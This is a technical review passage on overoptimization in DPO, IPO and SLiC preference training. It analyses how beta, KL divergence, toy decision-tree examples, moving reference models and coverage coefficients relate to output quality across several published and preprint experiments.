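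The same paper tests objectives that maximise the win rate directly, minus a KL penalty. Across these runs, the training loss was significantly associated with the win rate on test prompts (p = 0.00008), but beta was not (p = 0.13). This suggests that how well the optimisation succeeded mattered more than the choice of beta. The result is consistent with the finding that loss is a poor guide to quality in DPO, IPO and SLiC, because the loss in these runs partly measures the win rate itself.

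Stopping early requires choosing a checkpoint, and noise in the win rates makes this harder. If the true win rate is flat, the highest measured win rate among four checkpoints will be about 3 points too high. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its win rate on another removes this bias, but the chosen checkpoint could still be the wrong one.

KL itself could serve as a stopping signal, as it already does in reinforcement learning. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search over training settings that stops a run when the relative increase in KL stays above a threshold for several consecutive steps, or when training reward falls quickly or stays at zero. The thresholds are strict to avoid discarding promising settings.

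This rule removes unstable runs but would be a poor way to find the peak in quality. If KL grows with the square of the number of updates, it increases by 10% per update at update 20, about 1% at update 180 and 0.3% at update 700. Relative growth is therefore highest at the start, while quality is still improving, and lowest late in training, when the Pythia policies were getting worse.

A limit on the KL value would suit direct alignment better. If quality follows the same curve against KL at every beta, a developer who has found the peak once could stop later runs at that KL without running a judge each time. The KL estimates are precise enough for this, but the win rates are much noisier, so finding the peak would take several runs or many more prompts. The limit also might not carry over to another model or dataset.

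## A toy decision tree: where the probability goes when preferences are few

Two policies can have the same low loss on the preference pairs but very different KL divergences from the reference, so developers have to measure KL separately. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trace overoptimization partly to this problem, and they illustrate it with examples small enough to work through by hand.

### Three responses and two contradictory preferences

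Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains two pairs with opposite labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. Neither contains C. If the margin of the first pair is ρ, the margin of the second is −ρ, and the average DPO loss is

½ · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + ½ · log(1 + exp(βρ)).

This is smallest at ρ = 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.693, at every β. Because the reference gives A and B equal probabilities, ρ is zero whenever the policy does too, however small those probabilities are. The table shows some examples at β = 1.

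| Probability of A, B, C | ρ | DPO loss | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.70 |
| 0.05%, 0.05%, 99.9% | 0 | 0.693 | 1.09 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.69 | 0.752 | 0.20 |

The margin is undefined at exactly 0%, 0% and 100%, but a policy can approach that point while keeping the minimum loss. The policy in the last row has the highest loss, although it is closer to the reference than three of the others.

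IPO has the same problem, since its average loss here is 1 + β²ρ². SLiC's loss is 1 for every ρ between −1/β and 1/β, so it doesn't even determine the ratio between A and B.

The RLHF objective would distinguish these policies, because it contains the KL divergence and requires a reward for every response, including C. DPO's loss contains no information about C's reward. The policy with 90% of its probability on C is optimal at β = 1 if C's reward is 2.9 points above the others, and at β = 0.1 if it is 0.29 points above, and no pair in the dataset rules out either gap.

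### More responses than comparisons

The general argument comes from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which made it for a method that trains robots on preferences. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues adapted the argument to language models.

We can write the policy as a list of log-ratios, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), with one entry for every possible response to every prompt. Each comparison is then a row with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the list gives that comparison's margin, ρ. Any change to the list that gives zero when multiplied by every row leaves all the margins, and therefore the loss, unchanged. These changes form the null space of the comparisons.

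The null space is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about 10¹⁴¹ possible 30-token texts. The Reddit dataset has 92,000 comparisons, and each removes at most one direction from the null space. Requiring the probabilities to add up to one adds only one equation per prompt.

Probability moves out of the dataset when the log-probabilities of all the dataset's responses to a prompt fall by the same amount and the probability of an unseen response rises until the total is one again. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues present the first step as a condition that is hard to meet but possible when preferences conflict. It is easier to meet than they suggest, because lowering both log-probabilities in a pair equally always preserves ρ. The conflict in the three-response example isn't needed for this step, but it gives DPO a finite minimum.

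Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analysed datasets without conflicts, in which every response appears in only one pair. If the policy can set each response's probability separately, it minimises the DPO loss when the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero and the preferred ones keep any positive probability. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to unseen responses. They conclude that beta can slow the approach to such a policy but can't change which policies minimise the loss. This applies to DPO because its margins are unbounded. Under IPO and SLiC, beta sets a finite target for ρ, but many policies can meet it.

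Hejna and colleagues broke the ties by multiplying the rejected response's log-probability by a factor λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, raising both log-probabilities by 2 raises the difference in the loss by 1, so the loss favours policies that keep probability on the responses in the data. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) instead splits the DPO loss into a part that uses the preferences and a regulariser that doesn't need labels, so developers can apply the regulariser to responses outside the pairs. The standard DPO, IPO and SLiC losses include neither correction.

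### Why training would move towards unseen text

Training doesn't necessarily reach the bad minima. In the three-response example, the two contradictory pairs cancel at the reference policy, so an update on both leaves the policy unchanged. If the only preference were for A over B, and each response had its own adjustable score, training would raise A's score and lower B's by the same amount, which would slightly reduce C's probability.

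Language models don't have a separate score for each response, so an update on one response changes the probabilities of others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares a step on one pair with a step on a whole dataset. The single-pair step hardly changed the probabilities of other responses, whereas training on the dataset lowered the probabilities of many preferred responses.

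Fisch and colleagues show how shared parameters can produce this result in a bag-of-words model, which scores each word separately and ignores word order. If the vocabulary has four equally likely words and the preference is for "the cat sat" over "the dog sat", training raises the score of "cat", lowers that of "dog" and leaves the other two unchanged. "Cat" becomes more likely at every position, so the model increasingly produces it in place of "the" and "sat" as well.

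| ρ | IPO beta with this target | "the cat sat" | "cat cat cat" | KL per response (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.1% | 5.8% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.9% | 47% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.004% | 96% | 3.9 |

The preferred sentence's probability rises slightly, then falls almost to zero. All three losses move the model along the same path, because they all depend on ρ and the gradient of ρ is the same at every step. IPO stops when ρ reaches its target, SLiC stops when ρ reaches 1/β, and DPO continues to increase ρ.

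Beta predicts the drift well in this example, although the loss alone doesn't determine it. The starting point, the model's structure and gradient descent determine which of the many policies with the same ρ training reaches. The null-space argument is therefore compatible with the Pythia runs, where KL clearly depends on beta. The argument explains why beta doesn't guarantee a particular amount of drift, but it can't be used to predict how far a given run will drift.

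### One preference in a tree of 27 sequences

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues built a small decision tree to study training in a setting closer to a language model. At each of three steps, the policy chooses one of three actions, as a language model chooses its next token, and the choices so far determine its position in the tree. The tree has only 27 possible sequences, so they could calculate the probability of every one throughout training.

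The policy was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step with the same parameters. The researchers labelled the actions 0, 1 and 2 and first trained the network to imitate three demonstrations, 000, 110 and 222. Perfect imitation would have put a third of the probability on each, as in the example with A, B and C. They then trained the network on a single preference, 110 over 000, with DPO, IPO and SLiC at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

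With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the preference pair, mostly to a few of them, and the pair's total probability could fall sharply. The network may have learned to favour action 1 in general, much as the bag-of-words model learned to favour "cat", but the researchers didn't test why particular sequences gained probability.

The trends were similar at all three betas. Beta therefore seems to have little effect on where probability goes, but the curves were too noisy to exclude moderate differences. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, so the researchers repeated the run three times and again got noisy curves. They saw similar noise with IPO and SLiC. They attribute the variation to the many solutions that the DPO loss allows. A learning rate too high for such a small problem could also cause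 it, and the repeated runs don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The tree refutes the claim that these losses by themselves keep a policy on its training data, because it provides a counterexample for each loss. Neither human disagreement nor the size of a language model can explain these counterexamples.

The toy tree can't show how much probability moves to unseen texts in a language model. A real dataset has tens of thousands of preferences, and what a model learns from one pair constrains its behaviour on others. Almost everything a language model writes is also absent from the dataset, both before and after preference training, because any particular text is so improbable. If the reference model gives each token of a 38-token summary a probability of 50%, the whole summary has a probability of about 4 in a trillion. Output quality depends on whether the unseen texts that gain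 probability are good or bad. The tree has no gold judge and no measure of quality beyond its one preference, so it can't explain why win rates peak or at what KL.

### Falling probabilities and the forward KL

In language models, preferred responses often become less likely during training, which is the most visible sign of probability moving elsewhere. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on this effect and still treats it as a problem to solve. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found the effect on a test set, where the average log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell.

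The argument that such a fall is normal after fine-tuning on the preferred responses comes from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*. The following identity shows when it holds. If p is the distribution of preferred responses in the data, then

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π), with y drawn from p.

If fine-tuning has made π_ref match p, the first term on the right is zero and the average log-ratio equals the negative of the forward KL. If π_ref matches p poorly, the first term is positive, and the average can rise as the policy moves closer to the preferred responses.

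Their experiment on Reddit summaries fits the identity. When they fine-tuned before DPO, the implicit rewards fell. Without fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend, and the reward of preferred responses stayed above zero. The size of the fall therefore measures drift only to the extent that the reference matches the preferred responses. The Pythia runs started with fine-tuning. Plotted against the approximate forward KL, their win rate rose and then fell, both at the end of the epoch and with the intermediate checkpoints included. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also fitted the formula from Gao and colleagues to these curves.

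A fall in the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses doesn't by itself show whether the drift is useful or harmful. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that this probability gradually declined under DPO, and inferred that other responses gained, including irrelevant ones. Other responses must have gained because probabilities sum to one, but they could also include better answers than those in the dataset.

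*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that probability can flow to other responses that are already likely under the starting model. In its experiment with standard DPO, such a response gained probability along with the preferred responses. So rising preferred probabilities don't rule out leakage either.

A more direct test would score many kinds of text under both models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a fixed evaluation set that includes unrelated and scrambled responses alongside the training pairs. If scrambled text gains probability, the drift is clearly harmful. The 2024 beta sweeps didn't include such a check, so their KL values show how far a policy moved but not what kind of text it moved towards.

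### Optimistic values for unseen tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues showed that a language model's scores for the next token, multiplied by beta, can be read as estimates of future reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues build on this result to explain how a small beta carries errors about unseen text back to earlier tokens.

When β is small, an error on just one of many possible tokens makes these estimates too optimistic. Suppose a partial response has 100 equally likely next tokens under the reference, and the learned reward wrongly assigns one of them a value of 1 and the rest 0. The partial response's value is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. Reinforcement learning from fixed datasets has a similar problem, known as bootstrapping from out-of-distribution actions. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it could explain why a policy that fits the preference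 pairs well may still write poor summaries.

This is an interpretation of the trained policy, since DPO never calculates these values or trains on them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, so describing a policy this way doesn't show that optimism caused its errors. The calculation also holds the token values constant as beta changes. This is roughly right for responses in the dataset, because the losses fit βρ to the preferences, but the losses don't determine values for unseen tokens at any beta.

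The account predicts that more probability goes to wrongly valued sequences when beta is small. The tree runs showed similar trends for beta from 0.01 to 0.5, so they don't support the prediction. But they are a weak test, because the curves were noisy and an error can propagate back over only three steps.

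## Later runs at fixed beta: more epochs, other models, other datasets

Showing that a change to DPO helps requires training ordinary DPO on the same data, so papers that propose such changes are a good source of new fixed-beta measurements. Most of these measurements are on newer models than the 2024 sweeps used. But a change looks better when compared with a badly tuned DPO run, so we also have to ask how carefully the researchers tuned ordinary DPO.

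Three of these papers measured KL as well as quality. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to test their importance-sampling correction. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) used Pythia 2.8B to test what happens when the reference policy changes during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, which varies beta from pair to pair, used Gemma-2-2B. The table describes only the plain runs.

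| | Llama-3.2-3B | Pythia 2.8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reddit summaries | Anthropic-HH | Anthropic-HH |
| Method | DPO | DPO and IPO | DPO |
| Beta | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | within 0.01–0.3 (DPO) and 0.006–0.2 (IPO) | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Judge | 8-billion-parameter reward model | GPT-4, scores from 1 to 10 | PairRM, a model that compares two answers |
| KL | per response, plotted as its square root | probably per token | unit not stated |

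The IPO betas are twice those in the paper, because its loss has the halved target 1/(2β).

### Two epochs on Reddit summaries

Nguyen and colleagues trained for two epochs with three random seeds per setting. Their gold reward model labelled the training pairs and later judged the policies, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The model agreed with the human labels on 75.2% of validation pairs. To measure the win rate, they sampled two summaries for each of 512 prompts and compared them with the preferred summaries in the dataset.

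For DPO, DPO with Park and colleagues' length penalty, and DPO with an added supervised loss, win rate at β = 0.01 rose and then fell while KL kept growing. Nguyen and colleagues report that the win rates peaked after 30 to 40% of the data. Whether that means a share of one epoch or of the whole two-epoch run, the peak came before the policy had seen any pair twice. Repetition therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have deepened it in the second epoch.

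In the Pythia runs on Reddit summaries, the early peak roughly coincided with the end of the learning-rate warm-up, so the full learning rate could have caused the decline. Nguyen and colleagues warmed up for only 100 updates of 64 pairs each. If they had about as many pairs as the Pythia study, their peak came at least 400 updates in. By then their cosine schedule had already lowered the rate to between 65 and 95% of its maximum, depending on how we read "30 to 40%". So the decline can start without a rising learning rate. The maximum of 10⁻⁶ may still have been too high, but nobody repeated the runs at a lower one to check.

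Three seeds are also an improvement on the single runs of 2024. In a separate Anthropic-HH experiment, with one epoch at β = 0.05, DPO's win rate had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point between seeds. If the policies from all seeds answered the same prompts, this figure excludes the error from the choice of prompts, which is closer to three points for 256 prompts. The small number of prompts may therefore have been a bigger problem in the earlier studies than differences between training runs. Seeds could differ more at smaller betas, where the policy drifts further.

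In the same experiment, the effect of the length penalty depended on the judge. With a reward model as judge, the penalty raised DPO's win rate against the dataset's answers from 81.8% to 83.9%. With a GPT-4-class judge (GPT-4o mini, according to the appendix), it lowered the win rate from 71.1% to 58.0%. Measured quality could easily peak at different KL values under two judges that disagree this much about length.

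Nguyen and colleagues say they used Schulman's KL estimator, but the formula in their appendix adds π/π_ref − 1 to each log-ratio, where Schulman's adds π_ref/π − 1. On samples from the policy, the printed term doesn't average to zero and can be enormous. The paper reports a square-root KL of about 5.5 for one group of runs, which is a KL of about 30 nats. At that KL, a typical response is about 10¹³ times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so the printed formula would have given values in the trillions. The error is therefore probably in the text and not in the code.

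A second mismatch, between the sampling and the KL formula, is harder to dismiss. The researchers sampled the summaries for the gold judge at temperature 0.7 and left out the least likely tokens, which makes a policy's output more predictable and often better, but the KL formula describes the unaltered policy. If the damage from drift is mostly in unlikely tokens, this sampling hides part of it, and the true peak could be at a lower KL than the curve shows.

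### Quality against KL on dialogue

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic-HH with DPO and IPO at several betas. GPT-4 scored the answers for coherence, correctness, level of detail, helpfulness and harmlessness, and they plotted the average score against the KL from the supervised fine-tuned model. With both losses, quality began to fall at high KL. Tang and colleagues had already found this for IPO on dialogue labelled by a gold model, and these results show that it also happens with human labels.

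Each point in this plot is a finished run, so the plot shows how quality depends on beta but not when it peaked during training. The differences are also small, with nearly all the average scores, including those of the modified methods, between 6.3 and 7.2. Each average comes from only 150 prompts, so if scores for single answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, its standard error is about 0.16. A dip at one beta could be chance, though a decline across several betas and two losses is less likely to be.

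The researchers also chose those 150 prompts for their provocative content, but measured KL on the whole test set. A policy could drift much further on ordinary prompts than on provocative ones, or the reverse, so the two axes don't measure quite the same behaviour.

The KL values for DPO and its modified versions range from about 0.05 to 0.4. They are much more plausible as per-token values, equivalent to 5 to 40 nats for a 100-token answer, because per-response values this small would be far below those in the other studies. Gorbatovski and colleagues define drift as KL(π_ref ‖ π) when explaining their method, so their numbers may not measure KL in the same direction as the others in this report.

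They judged that β = 0.05 gave DPO the best trade-off between quality and KL, and they used β = 0.01 for IPO, which is 0.02 in the notation used here. DPO's best beta was 2.5 times IPO's, close to the factor of two that Tang and colleagues' expansion predicts. The betas tested were widely spaced, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B with DPO for one epoch at each of four betas, the largest fifty times the smallest, and changed nothing else. PairRM compared the model's answers with the preferred responses in the test data. The paper reports the results as a frontier, which can hide a decline in quality, as in the film-review experiment. Because the four results come from finished runs, they also can't show when quality peaked within the epoch. The paper describes a rise and then a fall in quality as common in direct alignment, but it cites the Pythia sweep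 for this.

### Drift at each beta

None of the three papers directly tests how well beta predicts KL, but the Llama runs allow an indirect check. Nguyen and colleagues' correction multiplies each pair's loss by the probability ratios π/π_ref of its two responses. If training has lowered the log-probability of each response by 3, the weight is exp(−6), or about 0.0025, and the pair has almost no effect on training. As the policy moves away from the dataset, the weights shrink and training nearly stops by itself at about 30 nats per response.

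Plain DPO ended at a much higher KL than the weighted version at β = 0.01, but at a lower KL at β = 0.1. If the weighted runs stopped near 30 nats at both betas, the KL of plain DPO fell from above 30 nats to below 30 as beta rose from 0.01 to 0.1. This comparison doesn't show how much it fell at the middle setting or whether the steps were even.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio π/π_ref on the training responses fell during training, so those responses became less likely overall. Other studies found similar falls. However, even for fresh samples from the reference model, where the true average is one, the measured average can fall below one if a few rare responses have gained most of the probability and the sample includes none of them.

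Gorbatovski and colleagues assume that a smaller beta lets DPO and IPO move further from the reference model, and they conclude that lowering beta isn't enough to match their method. This assumption is consistent with KL falling as beta rises, although in a later experiment on Qwen3-4B, the smallest beta didn't always produce the most drift.

A single beta can also restrain individual pairs very unevenly. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* lists a few extreme pairs from a DPO policy trained on Anthropic-HH at β = 0.1. In one, about the singer Bessie Smith, the preferred response is little more than two Wikipedia links and the rejected one is a long, rambling biography. The policy's margin for this pair was 88. In another, about baking baguettes, the preferred response gives long instructions and the rejected one only promises a guide. The margin for this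 pair was −43, so the policy had moved strongly against the label.

If these figures are values of ρ, IPO's target at the same beta would have been 10 for both pairs. If they already include the factor β, as the paper's definition implies, ρ is ten times as large, which seems too large for texts of this length. The first pair is an example of the problem that Azar and colleagues described. Its label is doubtful, but DPO was trained on only one label for the pair and kept increasing the margin. In both pairs the longer response lost probability relative to the shorter one. This would happen if training made all the dataset's text less likely per token, because the decrease adds up over more tokens in a longer text. The two pairs were selected for being extreme, so they can't show that this pattern is typical.

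### What a moving reference does to the KL

Gorbatovski and colleagues replace the frozen reference with a recent version of the policy. The "hard" variant copies the policy into the reference every τ training steps (usually 512). The "soft" variant mixes the two models' parameters after every step, with weight α (usually 0.6) on the policy. Beta then restrains the policy relative to the latest reference, and the loss doesn't include the supervised fine-tuned model where training started.

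The consequences for KL can be large. Suppose training reaches the optimum for a reward r before each hard update. The first stage multiplies the original reference by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k stages the policy is

π_k(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β) / Z_k(x).

If k stages optimize the same reward at the same beta, each using the previous stage's policy as its reference, the final optimal policy is the same as for a single run with the original reference at beta divided by k. Four stages at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much drift as a single run at β = 0.025. The total KL is not generally the sum of the stages' KL values. If the rewards of the original reference's responses follow a normal distribution, KL grows with the square of the exponent's coefficient, so four stages of 1 nat each end 16 nats from that reference.

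The soft version weakens the restraint even more. With α = 0.6, the old reference's parameters have a weight of only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, after five steps. The reference stays so close to the policy that ρ remains near zero, where the gradients of DPO, IPO and SLiC are all close to full strength. The length of training and the learning rate then limit the total drift, and beta has little effect on it. KL measured only from the current reference would greatly understate this drift. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoid this by measuring KL from the original model.

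At low KL, these policies lay on the same curve as plain DPO and IPO, but at high KL they scored better and reached a higher peak. So a good policy can be further from its starting point than the KL at which plain DPO starts to get worse. Quality may still depend only on KL across different betas and checkpoints of one training method, but this result is evidence against extending that to other methods.

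The proposed explanation is that the loss flattens as ρ grows. For DPO, one part of the curvature is proportional to σ(βρ) · σ(−βρ), which falls from 0.25 at ρ = 0 to 0.007 at βρ = 5. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that once training has begun to lower the probability of the dataset's responses, this flatness makes the process hard to reverse, and that updating the reference restores the curvature by returning ρ to zero. One difficulty for this hypothesis is that quality fell most at small betas in the sweeps, even though a smaller beta keeps the curvature higher at a given ρ. The larger margins that a small beta permits could offset that effect.

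They also repeated the experiment with the small decision tree, this time with 100 seeds. On average, DPO and IPO still moved probability to sequences outside the training data, so the effect wasn't due to a few unusual seeds. With a moving reference, probability moved to the preferred sequence instead.

### Equal KL, unequal coverage

Policies at the same KL can differ in quality because KL says little about how reliable the training signal is for the text they now write. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make this argument with a quantity from reinforcement learning theory, the coverage coefficient:

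C = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

They assume that the preference pairs come from the reference policy. When C is small, the policy writes the kind of text that the reference also writes fairly often, so the data contain information about it. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio of policy to reference probabilities, and the logarithm shrinks very large ratios.

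The table compares two policies with the same KL. The first produces only responses that together make up 35% of the reference's output, and keeps their relative frequencies. The second raises one response's probability from one in a million to 10% and scales all the others down slightly.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Coverage coefficient C | Possible error in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 35% of the reference's output | 1.06 | 2.9 | 0.017 |
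| Raises one rare response to 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The last column assumes a learned reward whose root-mean-square error on the reference's own responses is 0.01. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's average reward is at most √C times 0.01. For the second policy, the worst case is that the whole error falls on the rare response. The reward for that response is then wrong by 10 points, and this would be hard to detect in the data because the response appears once in a million samples. The KL penalty is still the same for both policies.

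Huang and colleagues propose also penalising the χ² divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. Under a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can make a response more likely by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. With the added penalty, the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are roughly 22,000 and 11. Their method, χPO, replaces each log-ratio log z in the DPO loss with z + log z.

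Huang et al. (2024) prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well. The known guarantees for DPO require data that cover every policy the model could represent. They also construct a case in which DPO fails at every value of beta, because a small beta leads to overoptimization and a large one keeps the policy too close to the reference to improve much. If this happens in practice, the decline in quality comes partly from the loss, not only from a lack of information in the preference pairs, and tuning beta more carefully can't fully prevent it.

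For whole responses, however, the bound is too loose to be useful. C is always at least exp(KL), so a policy that has drifted by 30 nats has a coverage coefficient of at least 10¹³, and the bound multiplies the reward error by more than three million. Like the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived, it leaves out generalization from one text to similar ones. The argument explains why KL is an incomplete measure of risk, but we can't use it to predict the KL at which a DPO run will start to get worse.

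Nguyen and colleagues' Llama runs provide some independent evidence. At β = 0.01, χPO was the only earlier remedy they tested that didn't overoptimize. DPO with an added supervised loss did overoptimize, which fits Huang and colleagues' proof that this remedy can fail unless the set of possible policies meets a condition that language models don't satisfy. But χPO applies an extra penalty at the same β, so it may have done better simply because it stayed closer to the reference model. A comparison at equal KL would test this.

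A stricter penalty doesn't always help. On Anthropic-HH at β = 0.05, χPO had a win rate of 67.2% under the GPT judge, about four points below plain DPO. Their reward-model scores were almost equal.

### How the baselines were tuned

The Llama comparison at β = 0.01 is probably the least favourable to plain DPO. Every method had the same learning rate and trained for two epochs, although DPO had peaked long before the end. A developer would have stopped earlier or chosen a larger beta. Nguyen and colleagues also tested several clipping thresholds for their own method, and the best one gave a win rate of about 92%. The decline in plain DPO is still real, since they measured it with three seeds, but the gap at the end of training reflects how long they trained more than the best DPO can do.

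Gorbatovski and colleagues selected a beta for each loss before comparing the finished models, and their plain runs performed better. They made 12 comparisons between DPO and the two versions of the moving reference, using two datasets and Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred plain DPO in four of them, and plain IPO to its modified forms in five of 12. The researchers used the same α and τ throughout, so separate tuning might have improved the modified methods, but a weak baseline would probably not have won so often.

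On Gemma, all methods used the same learning rate and the same four betas, which is fair to plain DPO. The version with a moving reference drifted further than plain DPO and did worse than the new method at equal KL, but it may have been at a disadvantage because its hard version updated the reference every 128 steps. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' own test on Anthropic-HH, that interval gave no advantage over plain DPO, with 39.8% wins and 40.0% losses, while updating every 512 steps did. A shorter training run may need more frequent updates, so 128 steps isn't necessarily a bad choice for Gemma.

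Both papers also compare their methods with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and both give DPO a length-corrected win rate of 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Both copied this figure from an earlier paper on SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, so the agreement isn't a replication. For the variant that adjusts beta for each pair, the researchers searched over four learning rates and three values of ε. They fixed the starting beta at 0.01, which had worked best for DPO in the SimPO paper.

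## Qwen3-4B runs in which the smallest beta does not drift furthest

In the sweeps described so far, a smaller beta generally gave a higher KL. Few of them went below a beta of 0.01, and the largest sweeps used optimisers that rescale the gradient before each update. For an August 2026 preprint, a single researcher trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with DPO at betas down to 0.0005. The optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which only multiplies each gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. KL was highest at β = 0.0025 and fell on both sides of it.

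### Fourteen betas on HelpSteer3

The researcher trained on 36,299 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, Nvidia's public dataset of human judgements. Each run went through them six times in batches of 24, for about 9,000 updates, with the same learning-rate schedule at every beta. The researcher used LoRA, which freezes the model's own parameters and trains a small set of added ones, here about 33 million. To estimate KL, the researcher sampled eight responses to each of 256 held-out prompts. The preprint calls the result "forward KL", but this report calls it measured KL because the samples come from the policy.

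| Beta | Runs | KL per token (nats) | Mean margin ρ on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 4 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 5 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 0.84 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.29 | 45 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.075 | 2 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 15 |

When β rose from 0.002 to 0.01, KL fell from 0.83 to 0.54 nats per token, as the earlier sweeps suggested it would. But KL also fell when β was lowered from 0.002 to 0.0005, where the policy ended closer to the reference than at β = 0.075. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.014 nats at β = 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, so chance can't explain the reversal.

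For betas above the one where KL peaked, the table also shows how quickly KL fell as beta rose, which the Pythia sweep did not. Between β = 0.01 and β = 0.075, doubling beta roughly halved the KL. If the runs had reached the optimal policy and the rewards of the reference model's responses were normally distributed, doubling beta would have cut the KL to a quarter. Beta therefore predicted the direction of the change well in this range, but its effect was weaker than the theory implies for fully optimised policies.

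These are large drifts. At 1 nat per token, a 300-token answer has a KL of 300 nats. No judge scored the outputs across this sweep, so it shows how beta affects drift but not how quality changed.

### A slope that starts at half of beta

For one pair, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to ρ is

−βσ(−βρ).

Beta appears twice in the slope. Inside σ, it determines how soon the slope fades as the margin ρ grows, and a smaller beta lets ρ grow further before that happens. Beta also multiplies the whole expression, so a smaller beta makes the slope smaller at the start of training, when ρ = 0 and the slope's size is β/2.

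To combine the two effects, the researcher assumes that training stalls once the size of the slope falls below some tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for everything that ends a real run, including noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of updates. Setting βσ(−βρ) equal to τ gives 1 + exp(βρ) = β/τ, and solving for the margin gives

ρ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

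If β is 2τ or less, the initial slope is at or below the tolerance, so the model predicts no movement. The researcher calls this range the dead zone. As β increases above 2τ, ρ* rises steeply, peaks at a β of about 4.6τ, and then falls as the factor 1/β dominates.

With the tolerance τ set to 0.0006, ρ* is 0 at β = 0.001, about 424 at 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. It peaks near β = 0.0028, close to where the measured KL was highest. This agreement does not test the curve, because the researcher worked out τ from the position of the measured peak. Fitting the curve to the mean margins gave a similar τ, 0.00064, but the fit used the same runs and needed a free scale factor that reduced every predicted margin to about a third of its original value.

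The formula is useful only for the shape of the curve. The sizes were not meant to match, because the formula describes a single pair and the held-out margins are averaged over pairs that differ widely. At β = 0.0025, the median margin was 87, and one pair in twenty had a margin above about 700.

### Stopped, or still on the way

The predicted shape is also wrong at the smallest betas. A beta of 0.001 lies inside the predicted dead zone, yet those runs reached a KL divergence of 0.35 nats per token, more than the runs at β = 0.02. A simpler account that needs no tolerance fits the two smallest betas better.

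One SGD update changes the margin by approximately

η · g² · βσ(−βρ),

where η is the learning rate and g is the length of the gradient of ρ with respect to the parameters. While βρ is small, σ stays near one half, so the margin grows by about ½ηg²β per update. In these runs the learning rates add up to about 0.91, and the researcher's logs put g at about 250 for the average over a batch at the start of training. The total is a margin of roughly 28,000 times beta, which is 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001. The measured means were 16 and 28.

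This calculation is an inference from the logged values, and the close match is partly luck, because g grew during training. At β = 0.0025, where the policy moved much further, the same rule gives only 71 instead of the measured 152. Even so, it suggests that the runs with the smallest betas were still moving slowly, at a speed proportional to beta, and that training ended before they got far. If so, more epochs would raise their KL and shift the peak to a smaller beta.

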